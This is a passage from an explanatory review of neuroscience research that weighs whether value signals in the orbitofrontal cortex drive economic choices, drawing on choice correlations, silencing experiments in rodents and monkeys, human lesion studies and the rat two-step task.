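C_k = ϑ / ϑ_k,

where ϑ is the smallest difference that the animal can reliably detect and ϑ_k is the smallest difference that an observer could detect from neuron k alone. In the last example, ϑ is 1 and ϑ₂ is 2, which again gives 0.5. Researchers can use this equation to test whether a readout is optimal without measuring the noise correlations. However, a neuron with no weight can satisfy it as well as any other.

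In principle, we could work backwards from the choice correlations to the weights if we knew the whole of Σ, which covers about 50 million pairs for 10,000 neurons. We would also need to record every relevant neuron, including those in other regions. If the electrode missed neuron 1 in the example, neuron 2 would appear to contribute to the choice.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues therefore combine choice correlations with the effects of inactivating whole regions. They analysed recordings from monkeys judging the direction of their own movement. Neurons in a parietal area predicted choices better than neurons in a temporal area, but only inactivating the temporal area impaired performance. These results could mean that the brain gives the parietal area too much weight or too little, depending on whether adding neurons averages out the noise or whether some of the noise looks exactly like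 the signal and never averages out. The researchers suggest measuring choice correlations in one area while the other is inactive, which would distinguish the two explanations without measuring Σ in full.

### Toss-up choices in the OFC

In *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (2013), Padoa-Schioppa applied the same reasoning to monkeys choosing between juices. If monkeys decide by comparing the signals of offer value cells, random fluctuations in those cells should tip decisions between equally attractive offers. To his surprise, the fluctuations did not seem to do so. Instead, these decisions correlated with how active chosen juice cells were before the offers appeared.

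The result for offer value cells is weaker evidence against their role than it seems. Experiments on choices usually report choice probability, which is how often an observer could predict the choice from one cell's activity. Chance is 0.5, and for a linear readout

choice probability ≈ 0.5 + (√2/π) C_k,

so a choice correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a choice probability of about 0.73. Now suppose that 10,000 cells contribute equally to a decision, half of them in favour of each juice. If their noise is independent, each has a choice correlation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and a choice probability of about 0.505. This would be very hard to detect, even though these cells fully determine the choice. If cells on the same side have a noise correlation of 0.01 and cells on opposite sides have none, the choice probability of each cell rises to about 0.53.

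Conen and Padoa-Schioppa examined this explanation in *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (2015). They found that noise correlations in the OFC are considerably weaker than those usually reported in sensory areas. They used their measurements to simulate 10,000 offer value cells. The average choice probability of the real cells fell between the simulated averages for a readout with equal weights and one with optimal weights. They concluded that the data support the idea that decisions are based mainly on offer value cells.

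The simulation answers an objection to this view by showing that we should expect small choice probabilities if the brain reads offer value cells. But the same choice probabilities could occur if the brain ignored the recorded cells and read others that shared some of their noise, as in the example with two neurons.

The activity of the chosen juice cells is ambiguous for a different reason. It came before the offers, so it could not have resulted from the choice that followed, but it might have biased the decision toward one juice. Hunt, in *What are the neural origins of choice variability?*, suggests interpreting such results with a network in which groups of neurons compete until one wins. The competition itself would then produce some of the variables that researchers find in the recordings. However, monkeys also tend to repeat their previous choice, and this tendency explained part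 of the variability in their decisions. If another region stored the previous choice and influenced both the chosen juice cells and the next decision, the cells' activity could predict the decision without affecting it.

Shi and colleagues found that when juices were offered one after the other rather than together, monkeys chose less accurately and their offer value signals were weaker. We would expect this if monkeys rely on these signals to choose. But sequential offers also demand more memory and attention, which could weaken the signals and impair the choices separately.

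### Intersection information

Choice correlation is measured with the offers held fixed, so it doesn't show whether a neuron carries information about value. For example, a neuron could predict choices only because its activity reflects a bias towards the left. Intersection information measures the overlap between the information that neural activity carries about the offer and the information it carries about the choice. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *MINT*, a software toolbox for such analyses, describe it as the part of the stimulus information in neural activity that informs behaviour.

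The definition depends on redundant information, which is information about one variable that each of two others provides. If S is the offer, R the neural response and C the choice, then

II = min[Red(S: R, C), Red(C: R, S)],

where Red(S: R, C) is the information about the offer that both the response and the choice provide, and Red(C: R, S) is the information about the choice that both the response and the offer provide. Taking the smaller of the two ensures that intersection information never exceeds the information that any pair of the three variables share.

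Suppose that an offer has a high or low value and appears on the left or right, with all four combinations equally common. The animal should accept high-value offers and reject low-value ones, but gets one in ten wrong. The table shows the intersection information for three neurons. Both of the neurons that follow value are also wrong on one trial in ten:

| What the neuron follows | Intersection information |
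|---|---|
| The side of the offer | 0 bits |
| Value, with errors unrelated to the animal's | 0.32 bits |
| Value, with the same errors as the animal | 0.53 bits |

The neuron that tracks the side carries one bit of information about the offer, but that information is unrelated to the choice. A decoder trained to predict the side from this neuron would work perfectly, so decoding alone could wrongly suggest that the brain uses this information to choose. Intersection information corrects that mistake.

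Intersection information can be positive even if the brain ignores the neuron. In the middle row, the neuron's errors are independent of the animal's, as they would be if the brain chose using a separate estimate of value. Its intersection information is still positive because the response and the choice both follow value. To detect a link beyond this shared dependence on value, researchers can shuffle the neuron's responses among trials with the same offer, which makes its errors unrelated to the animal's, and check whether the intersection information falls. For the neuron in the bottom row, shuffling would reduce it from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

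Even the full 0.53 bits would not show that the brain uses the recorded neuron's response to make the choice. Another region might judge the offer, make all the errors, and send its judgement both to the muscles and to the recorded neuron. The joint probabilities of offer, response and choice would then be the same as if the recorded neuron had made the decision, and so would the intersection information, which depends only on those probabilities.

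With a limited number of trials, chance patterns inflate estimates of information, and Lorenz and colleagues note that this error can be as large as the true value. They recommend estimating information directly from response probabilities only for groups of up to two or three neurons. For larger groups, researchers must first simplify the activity, often with a decoder, in which case the intersection information describes the decoder's output.

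### Decoding deliberation on single trials

Averaging over many trials can hide how a decision unfolds. If activity represents option A at some moments and option B at others, and the timing varies across trials, the average will look like a steady mixture of the two. Rich and Wallis (2016) followed single decisions with their decoder for amounts of juice. They trained it on trials with only one picture, where the activity should reflect only that picture's value, and applied it moment by moment to trials where the monkey chose between two pictures.

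Activity in the OFC alternated between the states for the two available options, and the pattern of alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate. This links the activity to deliberation more closely than a correlation between average activity and value does, because it concerns the course of each decision.

The alternation could partly be an artifact, because a decoder that must divide its confidence among a few possible states can appear to switch between them when it receives a noisy mixture. But noise unrelated to the decision should not predict how long the monkey takes, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result. A more serious alternative is that another region directs the monkey's attention to one option and then the other, and the OFC reflects the value of the attended option. Longer deliberation elsewhere would then produce more switching in the OFC.

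Recordings from rats give some reason to take this possibility seriously. At difficult choice points in a maze, rats sometimes pause and turn back and forth before setting off. Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, found that the representation of reward in the OFC increased immediately after each turn. They interpret this as the outcome the rat expected from a decision it had just made, so the signal may have been a consequence of deliberation. When rats reached a site and found no reward, OFC activity switched to represent the site that would have been rewarded. This came too late to affect that choice, although it might have helped the rats choose better next time. The maze task is very different from choosing between pictures, so these results do not show that the monkeys' OFC signals also came after their decisions.

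### Choice signals after silencing the recorded cells

Researchers can learn more from a choice-related signal by testing whether it persists when the neurons around the electrode stop firing. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, did this in visual areas MT and V4. Two monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving during recordings from MT, and two others judged whether a pattern was circular or radial during recordings from V4. The researchers silenced the neurons at the recording site with the drug muscimol, and the monkeys then performed worse in both tasks.

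Spikes disappeared after the injection, but electrodes also pick up local field potentials, which are voltage fluctuations from many cells and partly reflect their inputs. Hou and colleagues divided these fluctuations into frequency bands and calculated choice probabilities from the power in each band during the response to the stimulus:

| Frequency band | Before silencing | After silencing | How the researchers interpret it |
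|---|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 | Consistent with a causal influence on the decision |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 | Not a direct causal influence |
| Alpha and beta (5–30 Hz) | Varied between monkeys | Varied between monkeys | Partly an effect of the previous trial's outcome |

Before silencing, the high-gamma and low-gamma signals predicted the choice almost equally well. The choice signal appeared after about 101 milliseconds in high gamma, 110 in low gamma and 116 in alpha and beta, but these differences were not statistically reliable. Researchers often assume that a signal on its way to a decision should appear earlier than feedback from it, and these results are a reason not to rely on timing alone.

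The low-gamma result is the clearer of the two. The silenced neurons could not send spikes to the rest of the brain, so the remaining choice signal could not have affected behaviour through them. Hou and colleagues suggest that it came from feedback, or from noise shared with other areas that might have contributed to the decision. A signal with no causal role in the recorded area can therefore still reflect causal activity elsewhere.

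Whether the high-gamma signal was causal is less certain. Its disappearance shows that it depended on local spikes, and the impaired performance shows that the monkeys needed these areas. But feedback about the decision could also make local neurons fire, and the drug would remove that signal too. The drug also reduced field-potential power by 76% on average, but a general loss of signal cannot easily explain the difference between the bands, because the reduction was similar across frequencies and the choice signal in low gamma survived.

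In three of the four monkeys, alpha- and beta-band activity before the stimulus was more strongly related to the choice after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one. After silencing, all four showed this difference. This may be another case in which recent experience influences neural activity and choices separately.

Silencing had little measurable effect on decoding the stimulus. Using high-gamma activity from V4, a decoder identified the pattern with 63% accuracy before silencing and 62% afterwards (chance was 50%). After silencing, the decoder was therefore using information in tissue whose neurons could no longer pass it on. In MT, accuracy fell from 57% to 52%. This drop was not significant, but it is hard to interpret with so few sessions.

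### What adding a spike would reveal

Recordings can rule out some explanations. A signal cannot have caused a decision if it appears only afterwards, or be a copy of that decision if it appears before the offers. If a neuron's information about the offer does not overlap with information about the choice, it is unlikely to be guiding behaviour in the task. Recording more regions at once also makes it harder to attribute the results to an unrecorded source. But no recording can include every neuron, and a shared source can produce the same correlations as a causal signal.

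In the linear model, an intervention that adds δ spikes to neuron k and leaves the others unchanged shifts the sum that determines the choice by w_kδ. Unlike a choice correlation, this shift does not depend on the noise covariance. Adding spikes to neuron 2 therefore has no effect when the weights are 1 and 0, although its choice correlation is 0.5, but does change the choice when the weights are 1 and −0.5, where its choice correlation is zero. Real interventions rarely isolate one cell, and silencing a region may cause the brain to rely more on others, so their results also need interpretation.

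Padoa-Schioppa found that offer value cells barely predicted toss-up choices. He then said in Washington University School of Medicine's *Heads or tails?* (2013) that he wanted to "bias decisions by artificially manipulating the activity of specific groups of cells". *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) later reported that weak electrical stimulation of the OFC disrupted the comparison of values without altering the offer values themselves.

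## Does silencing a value-coding region change choices?

Silencing the OFC badly disrupted economic choices in some experiments on rats and mice and had no effect in others. The experiments used similar tasks, in which an animal chose between different amounts of two foods or drinks, as monkeys do in the juice experiments. The researchers compared the animal's choices with and without silencing.

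If these choices depend on value signals in the OFC, silencing it could change the choice curve in one of two ways. The OFC might supply only the value of each flavour, while another region encodes the amounts. With the OFC silenced, the animal would then choose by amount alone, and the relative value of the two goods, ρ, would move towards 1. Or the OFC might supply an estimate of each offer's total value, which the brain combines with estimates from other regions. Silencing would then make choices less consistent and flatten the curve, but ρ would stay about the same.

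### Practised choices in rats

In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) silenced the lateral OFC of rats with halorhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein that inhibits the neurons containing it. The rats' choices between foods did not change, but silencing disrupted their behaviour in a devaluation test, in which a rat learns that a cue predicts a food and the experimenters then make the food less attractive. A normal rat responds less to the cue afterwards, which shows that it takes the food's current value into account. Many researchers had assumed that economic choices depend on the same kind of value, so they would have expected silencing to change the rats' choices too.

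The lateral OFC might have been the wrong part to silence, because brain imaging in people tends to find value signals in the medial OFC. So Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, repeated the experiment there with six rats. The rats chose between pellets with flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate by touching one of two screens, where symbols showed the flavour and number of pellets. On half the trials, a laser silenced the medial OFC from the signal that a trial could begin until the rat touched a screen. In control sessions, the researchers blocked the cable so the light could not reach the brain.

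Neither feature of the choice curve changed. Over 50 sessions, the relative value of the pellets averaged 1.65 both with and without silencing, with a confidence interval from 1.56 to 1.74. The experiment could therefore have detected an average shift of 5 or 6%, and it clearly rules out a shift to 1. The noise in the rats' choices, which is the inverse of the curve's steepness, differed by only about 1% (0.83 against 0.84, interval 0.76 to 0.91). Preferences also stayed consistent across pairs. If a rat valued one pellet of A at two of B, and one of B at one and a half of C, it still valued one of A at about three of C.

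The journal eLife at first rejected the paper because a reviewer doubted that the silencing had worked. Neurons need several weeks to make enough halorhodopsin after researchers inject the virus that carries its gene, and the reviewer thought that testing had begun after only two or three. Gardner and colleagues replied that those two or three weeks were only the recovery period after surgery. Testing had begun after seven or eight weeks and lasted about eight more, and silencing had no effect early, midway or late in testing.

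The researchers also checked that silencing could affect neurons and behaviour. In brain slices from three of the rats, light made the neurons fire less. The other rats did a progressive ratio task, in which each reward requires more lever presses than the last. These rats gave up sooner when the laser light could reach the medial OFC than when the researchers blocked the cable. The difference was only about two rewards, but it went in the same direction in seven of eight comparisons.

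### New values and new pairs

Choices that depend on new information might need the OFC even if practised choices don't. *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 13 rats. The rats chose between two kinds of pellet on one day, and the next day they ate about 15 grams of one kind just before choosing again. In some sessions, the researchers silenced the lateral OFC, but only while the rats were choosing.

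Without silencing, the meal usually strengthened the preference the rats already had. After eating the pellet they liked less, they usually wanted it even less (10 of 11 sessions), and after eating the one they preferred, they usually wanted it even more (9 of 13). With the OFC silenced, preferences changed by similar amounts but in no consistent direction. The meal strengthened the rat's earlier preference in 10 of 23 sessions, compared with 19 of 24 without silencing.

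Silencing did not flatten the curves, so the rats could still choose consistently, but the meal no longer had its normal effect. The statistical evidence for this second result is modest, with a p-value of 0.043 in the key test of whether silencing altered the link between earlier preference and the change.

In *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020) then tested unfamiliar choices, silencing the lateral OFC in six rats and the medial OFC in seven. Some offers paired two familiar pellets in new amounts, such as three of one against eight of the other. The rats handled these as well as familiar offers, so they had not simply memorised a response to each display. Silencing either area had no clear effect on these choices.

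On other days, the rats chose between two pellets that they knew but had never seen offered together. Even without silencing, their choices in the first 44 trials differed from those on the following day, so they seemed to need some experience to settle on a preference. Silencing the lateral OFC made these differences larger, in both relative value and steepness, and they had not fully disappeared by the end of the session. Silencing the medial OFC had no significant effect. After the rats had two more days with the same pair, silencing the lateral OFC no longer had any effect.

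This is the most informative of the four experiments, because the animals, the task and the silencing method were the same throughout. It leaves open how the rats make practised choices. Habits would not explain how they coped with new amounts, but if they had stored a value for each pellet, they should not have needed practice with new pairs. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the rats use an internal model of how the foods compare, and that the lateral OFC is necessary only for adding new information to it. More simply, another region might learn an exchange rate for each pair, such as one A for two B. It could apply this rate to any amounts of A and B, but it would need a new rate for A and C.

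### Large effects in mice and rats

In Kuwabara and colleagues' experiment, mice chose between water and sugar water by licking a spout on the left or right. Two odours, one from each side, indicated which drink was on which side, and the concentration of each odour indicated the amount. The researchers silenced the lateral orbital area, the mouse counterpart of the monkey's OFC, by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons, which suppressed the other cells.

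In all seven mice, silencing flattened the choice curve. The relative value of the drinks also changed, rising in some sessions and falling in others. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed neither effect. In five of the seven mice, silencing also strengthened the tendency to favour one side and made the previous choice influence the next one more, whether by repeating it or switching. Kuwabara and colleagues conclude that mice fall back on stereotyped behaviour when they cannot compare values.

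The erratic relative values are weaker evidence of a change in valuation than they seem. The researchers calculate relative value as ρ = exp(−a₀/a₁), so any error in a₀ matters more when the steepness, a₁, is low. At the mice's normal average steepness of 1.19, an error of 0.2 in a₀ would change the estimate of ρ by about 18%. If silencing lowered the steepness to 0.4, the same error would change it by about 65%. Lower steepness alone would therefore make ρ vary more between sessions, even if the mice liked the two drinks as much as before.

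Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that silencing had a large effect on rats' choices. The rats chose between blackcurrant- and lemon-flavoured water. The direction of the stripes in a picture showed the flavour, and the size of the picture showed the amount. The researchers silenced neurons with another light-sensitive protein, SwiChR++, which one pulse of light switches on and another switches off. Silencing lasted from when the pictures appeared until the rat moved to make its choice.

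Silencing the ventrolateral OFC in 12 rats flattened their choice curves and slowed their easy choices. Their flavour preferences on silenced trials no longer correlated with those on normal trials. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, which receives input from the OFC, also flattened the curves, but flavour preferences stayed the same. Silencing only the fibres that run there from the OFC flattened the curves too. Silencing the prelimbic cortex or the mediodorsal thalamus had no visible effect, although other researchers have linked activity in both regions to value.

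The experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Animals and area | Choice | Silencing method | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, 2017 | Rats, lateral OFC | Familiar foods | Halorhodopsin | None found |
| Gardner and colleagues, 2018 | 6 rats, medial OFC | Familiar pellets | Halorhodopsin | Relative value 1.65 with and without silencing; noise changed by 1% |
| Gardner and colleagues, 2019 | 13 rats, lateral OFC | Familiar pellets after a meal of one | Halorhodopsin | Change matched earlier preference in 43% of sessions, against 79% normally |
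| Gardner and colleagues, 2020 | 6 rats, lateral OFC; 7 rats, medial OFC | New pairs of familiar pellets | Halorhodopsin | Lateral: less stable preferences on the first day, none found later; medial: none found |
| Kuwabara and colleagues, 2020 | 7 mice, lateral orbital area | Water or sugar water | Exciting inhibitory neurons | Flatter curves in every mouse; relative value varied more |
| Gore and colleagues, 2023 | 12 rats, ventrolateral OFC | Two flavours of water | SwiChR++ | Flatter curves, slower easy choices, altered flavour preferences |

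### Did practice make the OFC unnecessary?

Gardner and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to practice. Their rats had made hundreds of choices between many pairs of pellets, and might have needed the OFC only at the start. The 2020 experiment supports this directly, since the effect of silencing disappeared as the rats gained experience. The explanation also fits the result of Gore and colleagues, who trained their rats on one picture at a time and showed them pairs only in the choice sessions, to keep the rats from forming habits for particular combinations.

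This explanation fits the mice less well. Each mouse had at least five days of training on the full choice task and then about 15 test sessions, always with the same two drinks. That is far more practice with one pair than the rats had when they stopped needing the lateral OFC. Gardner and colleagues point out that the mice knew only one pair, whereas their rats had learned to compare many foods. The explanation therefore has to be that varied practice, rather than repetition alone, makes the OFC unnecessary. Training mice on several drinks before silencing the OFC would test this.

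### Was the silencing complete?

Kuwabara and colleagues suspect instead that the 2017 experiment did not silence the rats' OFC well enough. The virus infects neurons more reliably in mice than in rats, and exciting inhibitory neurons often suppresses an area more completely than halorhodopsin does. All the rats also did the choice task before the devaluation test. If their neurons were still making more halorhodopsin during the choice task, silencing would have been weaker then than in the devaluation test.

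Kuwabara and colleagues also question whether the devaluation test showed any effect of silencing. They noticed in the published graphs that the silenced group had already performed at a higher level than the control group in the last three training sessions, so the difference in the test might have existed before silencing. They did not do a full statistical reanalysis, and wrote only that the differences before and during silencing would "presumably be comparable".

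The later experiments answer most of these objections. Halorhodopsin in the lateral OFC did change rats' choices in 2019 and 2020, so it can silence the area well enough to affect this task. A gradual build-up of the protein cannot explain the 2020 result, because the effect was present at first and then disappeared. When Gore and colleagues used a form of halorhodopsin to silence the fibres from the OFC to the striatum, their rats' choices became less consistent.

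Incomplete silencing could still have contributed. A weakened OFC might be enough for familiar choices but not new ones. Using the method from the mouse experiment on highly practised rats would help settle this.

### Species, areas and neighbours

A difference between mice and rats cannot be the whole explanation, because Gore and colleagues found a large effect in rats. But their injections may have reached a different part of the OFC. Gore and colleagues aimed 4 mm in front of bregma, a landmark on the skull, while Gardner and colleagues' images of the lateral OFC show the silenced area at about 3 mm.

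The effect of silencing the OFC can depend on which part is silenced and when. *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex* (Panayi and Killcross, 2018) found that parts of the lateral OFC differ in function in rodents. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* (Murray, Moylan and colleagues, 2015) used a drug to silence either the front or the back of the OFC in monkeys, and lowered the value of one food by letting them eat a lot of it. Silencing the back part, area 13, before the meal impaired later choices, but silencing it between the meal and the choices did not. An experimenter who silenced area 13 only during choices would have concluded that the monkeys did not need it.

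In mice, the silencing may also have spread to neighbouring areas. The mouse brain is small, and areas that process smell lie just below the lateral orbital area. If the light or the virus reached those areas, the mice might have had trouble identifying the odours that stood for the offers. The reviewers of Kuwabara and colleagues' paper considered this the most important problem.

In response, Kuwabara and colleagues compared the spread of the virus in each mouse with how much its choices had suffered. Of 12 infected areas, only the lateral orbital area showed the expected relationship, with larger deficits in mice that had more infection there. But the analysis covered only five mice, fewer than the number of areas. The researchers used a lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, and they acknowledge that it cannot rule out a contribution from the olfactory areas. Better evidence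 comes from Gore and colleagues, whose rats chose between pictures. Smell cannot explain the deficit in those rats, so it need not explain the deficit in mice.

### Choosing a side without comparing values

The tasks also differed in ways unrelated to value. In Gore and colleagues' experiment, silencing the OFC impaired rats even when one side offered three drops of juice and the other offered nothing. A reviewer of the mouse experiment noticed something similar in its graphs, where the mice seemed to make more mistakes when there was only one odour and one rewarded side. On such trials, the animal only has to go to the side with the cue and doesn't need to weigh one reward against another.

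This might happen because, in both experiments, many of the recorded OFC neurons carried spatial information, such as which side the animal would choose. Silencing the OFC would remove these signals along with the value signals. As in the earlier example with two neurons, a region that only passes on a choice can seem necessary for valuing the options.

Gore and colleagues gave their rats a control task with a single picture in the centre of the screen and one possible response. Rats with a silenced OFC still responded faster when the picture signalled more juice, so they could see the picture, remember roughly what it was worth and move normally. But the rats no longer had to compare rewards or choose a side, so the task cannot show which of these two depended on the OFC.

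The rats in Gardner and colleagues' study also had to pick the left or right screen, so side selection alone would not explain the lack of effect. After enough practice, another region may have taken over both the comparison and the response.

### Damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe in people

Researchers cannot silence the human OFC as selectively as the rodent OFC, but strokes and tumours sometimes damage the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the medial OFC. Earlier studies found that people with such damage sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such choices violate transitivity, a basic requirement for describing preferences with a single scale of value.

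Noisy choices can produce the same cycle by accident. Suppose that a person always values A above B and B above C, but picks the better option in each pair only with probability p. One pass through the three pairs then gives a cycle with probability

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

This is 9% with p = 0.9 and 21% with p = 0.7, so more cycles may mean only that the person chooses less consistently.

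In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) separated the two explanations by asking people to make the same choices repeatedly. The options were artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. People with ventromedial damage chose less consistently than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. But their preferences were still transitive once the researchers accounted for this variability.

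This looks more like losing one contribution to valuation than losing value itself. The comparison with other frontal patients makes a general effect of brain injury less likely. But natural damage rarely follows the borders of a brain area, and it can cut fibres that connect other regions. The patients also had time to recover, so their choices may reflect how the rest of the brain adapted as much as what the damaged area normally does.

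### When silencing a useful region changes little

If the brain averages value estimates from two regions with equal and independent noise, silencing one of them raises the noise by 41%, as calculated earlier, provided that the brain then relies entirely on the other. The animal's sensitivity to value, which is proportional to the steepness of its choice curve, falls by only

1 − 1/√2 ≈ 29%.

An animal that used to choose an option 90% of the time would still choose it 82% of the time, even though both regions had contributed equally to every choice.

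The effect also depends on how well the brain adapts. Suppose that each region's noise has a standard deviation of 1, and that a later stage adds the same amount of noise of its own. The table shows what happens if the brain switches to the remaining region, and what happens if it continues to give half of its weight to a region that now sends nothing:

| Situation | Value signal | Total noise | Signal divided by noise |
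|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions active | 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| One silenced, brain relies on the other | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| One silenced, weights unchanged | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 |

Sensitivity falls by 13% in one case and 45% in the other, although the region contributed equally in both cases before it was silenced. The size of a silencing effect is therefore a poor measure of how much a region normally contributes.

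The rat data can still rule out some forms of redundancy. If the medial OFC were one of just two equally good sources of value, with no later noise, silencing it should have raised the noise in the rats' choices from 0.83 to about 1.17, which is far outside the interval that Gardner and colleagues report. The medial OFC could be one of two such sources only if about four fifths of the variance in the choices came from elsewhere. With six or more equal sources, the noise should rise by at most 10%, which the experiment could easily have missed. These calculations assume complete silencing, and partial silencing would make any effect smaller.

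### Compensation in the parietal cortex

The brain can also adapt while a region is silent. To examine this, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) inactivated the lateral intraparietal area on one side of the brain in four monkeys, as described in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*. This area is active while monkeys make visual decisions, but some earlier experiments had found that silencing it hardly affected decisions.

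At first the inactivation clearly biased the monkeys' decisions. The bias faded within a session, even though the area was still inactive, and weakened from one session to the next. Other pathways had apparently taken over. Averaging over whole sessions, or testing only animals that had already been through many sessions, could have hidden most of the effect.

This was an experiment on perception, so it does not show that the brain compensates equally quickly for lost value signals. But it suggests checking the earliest silenced trials in the experiments on value. After a reviewer asked about choices at the start of each session, Gardner and colleagues analyzed only the first four trials of each offer and still found no effect of silencing the medial OFC. However, this analysis needed 88 trials, so it could not have detected compensation that took only a few. The rats had also experienced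 silencing in earlier sessions.

The same caution applies to the regions that Gore and colleagues silenced without effect. Their rats may normally use the prelimbic cortex or the mediodorsal thalamus, but manage without either when the rest of the circuit is intact.

### When silencing disrupts choices for another reason

A large effect on choices shows that the animal needed something from the silenced region at that moment, or that the sudden loss of its activity disturbed another region. It does not show that the animal needed the value signal, because silencing might make the animal less attentive or less motivated, and either would flatten the choice curve.

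Both experiments with large effects include some evidence against this. In mice, silencing reduced licking by about 8%, but the sessions with the largest reductions were not the ones with the least consistent choices. In rats, larger rewards still led to faster responses in the control task with one picture, which suggests that motivation was intact. Attention is harder to rule out, because comparing two pictures takes more attention than watching one.

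Losing input can also disrupt a region that makes the decision. Gore and colleagues found that rats needed the dorsomedial striatum, and that activity in the OFC predicted the chosen side slightly earlier than activity in the striatum did. On average, the OFC led by 24 milliseconds when the rats chose the larger reward, but the striatum led by 45 milliseconds when they chose the smaller one. These results fit their view that the OFC sends information about the choice to the striatum.

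But if the fibres carry a choice that the rat has already made, silencing them would not show that the striatum uses values from the OFC. The rats also kept their flavour preferences when the researchers silenced these fibres, so information about flavour must have reached the decision by another route, from the OFC or elsewhere.

Silencing during the outcome could affect learning instead of choice, and Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) interpret the OFC's role in the two-step task as one of learning. This is unlikely to explain the results in rats, because in both rat studies the silencing ended once the rat had chosen or begun to move. In mice, the light stayed on for a second after the signal to respond, so it often overlapped with the reward. But in most sessions, silenced and normal trials came in random order, so poorer learning would have affected both and could not easily explain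 why the mice did worse on the silenced ones.

A better control would keep everything except the comparison of values. The animal would see a cue on the left or right and have to go to that side, with no reward on the other. Both tasks already included such trials, about 40% of the total in mice. If silencing caused many more errors when both sides offered a reward than when only one did, even on choices the animal normally finds just as easy, that would be better evidence that silencing disrupted the comparison. Changing the signal in a predictable direction would be even stronger evidence, as in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), where weak electrical stimulation made monkeys value individual offers more highly.

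## Is value in orbitofrontal cortex used for choosing or for learning?

Even if silencing the OFC makes an animal's choices worse, the value signals there may not drive choice, because animals also need value to learn. After a choice, an animal can compare the reward it got with the reward it expected, and adjust its expectation for next time. If the OFC supplies the expected value for this comparison, the brain uses the OFC's value signal to learn, and silencing the OFC will make later choices worse even if that signal is never an input to a choice.

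Most tasks cannot separate value's role in choosing from its role in learning, because the animal learns about the same options that it chooses between. Training the animal until it knows every option well doesn't fully solve the problem, since animals often keep adjusting to recent rewards even when the task gives them no reason to.

### The two-step task

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated choosing from learning by having rats choose between one pair of ports and collect water from another pair. A rat starts each trial by poking its nose into a central port, then chooses the left or right choice port. Each choice port leads to one of two outcome ports 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. A sound and then a light show the rat which outcome port is open, and it has to go there.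 One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times.

In the model that Miller and colleagues fitted to the rats' behaviour, a rat learns only the values of the outcome ports. After a visit to outcome port o, its value V(o) changes by the same rule as the action values described earlier:

V(o) ← V(o) + α[r − V(o)],

where r is 1 for water and 0 for none, and α is again the learning rate. The value of the other outcome port changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. When the next trial starts, the rat computes the value of each choice port c from the outcome ports it may lead to:

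Q(c) = P(left outcome | c)·V(left) + P(right outcome | c)·V(right).

The rat therefore computes the values of the choice ports from what it learns about the outcome ports, which it doesn't choose directly. Suppose the left choice port leads to the left outcome port 80% of the time and otherwise to the right one, and the outcome ports are worth 0.7 (left) and 0.3 (right). The left choice port is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the right one 0.38. If the rat chooses left but ends up at the right outcome port, a signal for the value of its choice should be 0.62, while a signal for learning should be 0.3.

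Suppose α is 0.4 and the rat now gets water. The value of the right outcome port rises to 0.58 and that of the left falls to 0.42. The left choice port is now worth 0.45 and the right 0.55, so the rat should switch to the right, even though a left choice has just earned it water. A rat that repeated successful choices would choose left again.

To measure how far the rats planned in this way, the researchers estimated how much each kind of trial made a rat repeat its choice. They combined the four estimates into a planning index:

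(common, water + uncommon, no water) − (common, no water + uncommon, water),

where "common" and "uncommon" refer to the 80% and 20% transitions. The index was large and positive in all 19 rats. Adding a process that learned the values of the choice ports directly did not improve the model's fit. If the rats had relied on such a process, they would have been learning about the ports they chose between, and the task would not have separated the two roles.

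The forced second step is also essential. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* describes a version in which two macaques chose at both steps, so they were again learning about options they had chosen.

### Which values the neurons carried

Miller and colleagues recorded 477 units, each a single neuron or a small group, from the OFC of six rats. For each unit, they measured how much adding a variable to the others reduced the error in predicting its firing. They tested significance by shifting the sequence of trials relative to the recordings, which preserves slow drift in both.

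| Variable | Likely role | Units | When most units carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the outcome port visited | Learning | 170 (36%) | Entering the outcome port |
| Value of the chosen port | Choice | 61 (13%) | Entering the choice port |
| Difference in value between the choice ports | Choice | 34 (7%) | Entering the outcome port |

Chance would give about 1% in each row, so the OFC does carry some information about the values of choices. But outcome value was the stronger signal, explaining on average about three and a half times as much of a unit's remaining variation as either of the other two. For the median unit the ratio was only about 1.6, so a minority of strongly responding units accounts for much of the difference in the averages. Even outcome value explained less than 1% of the remaining variation across the whole population.

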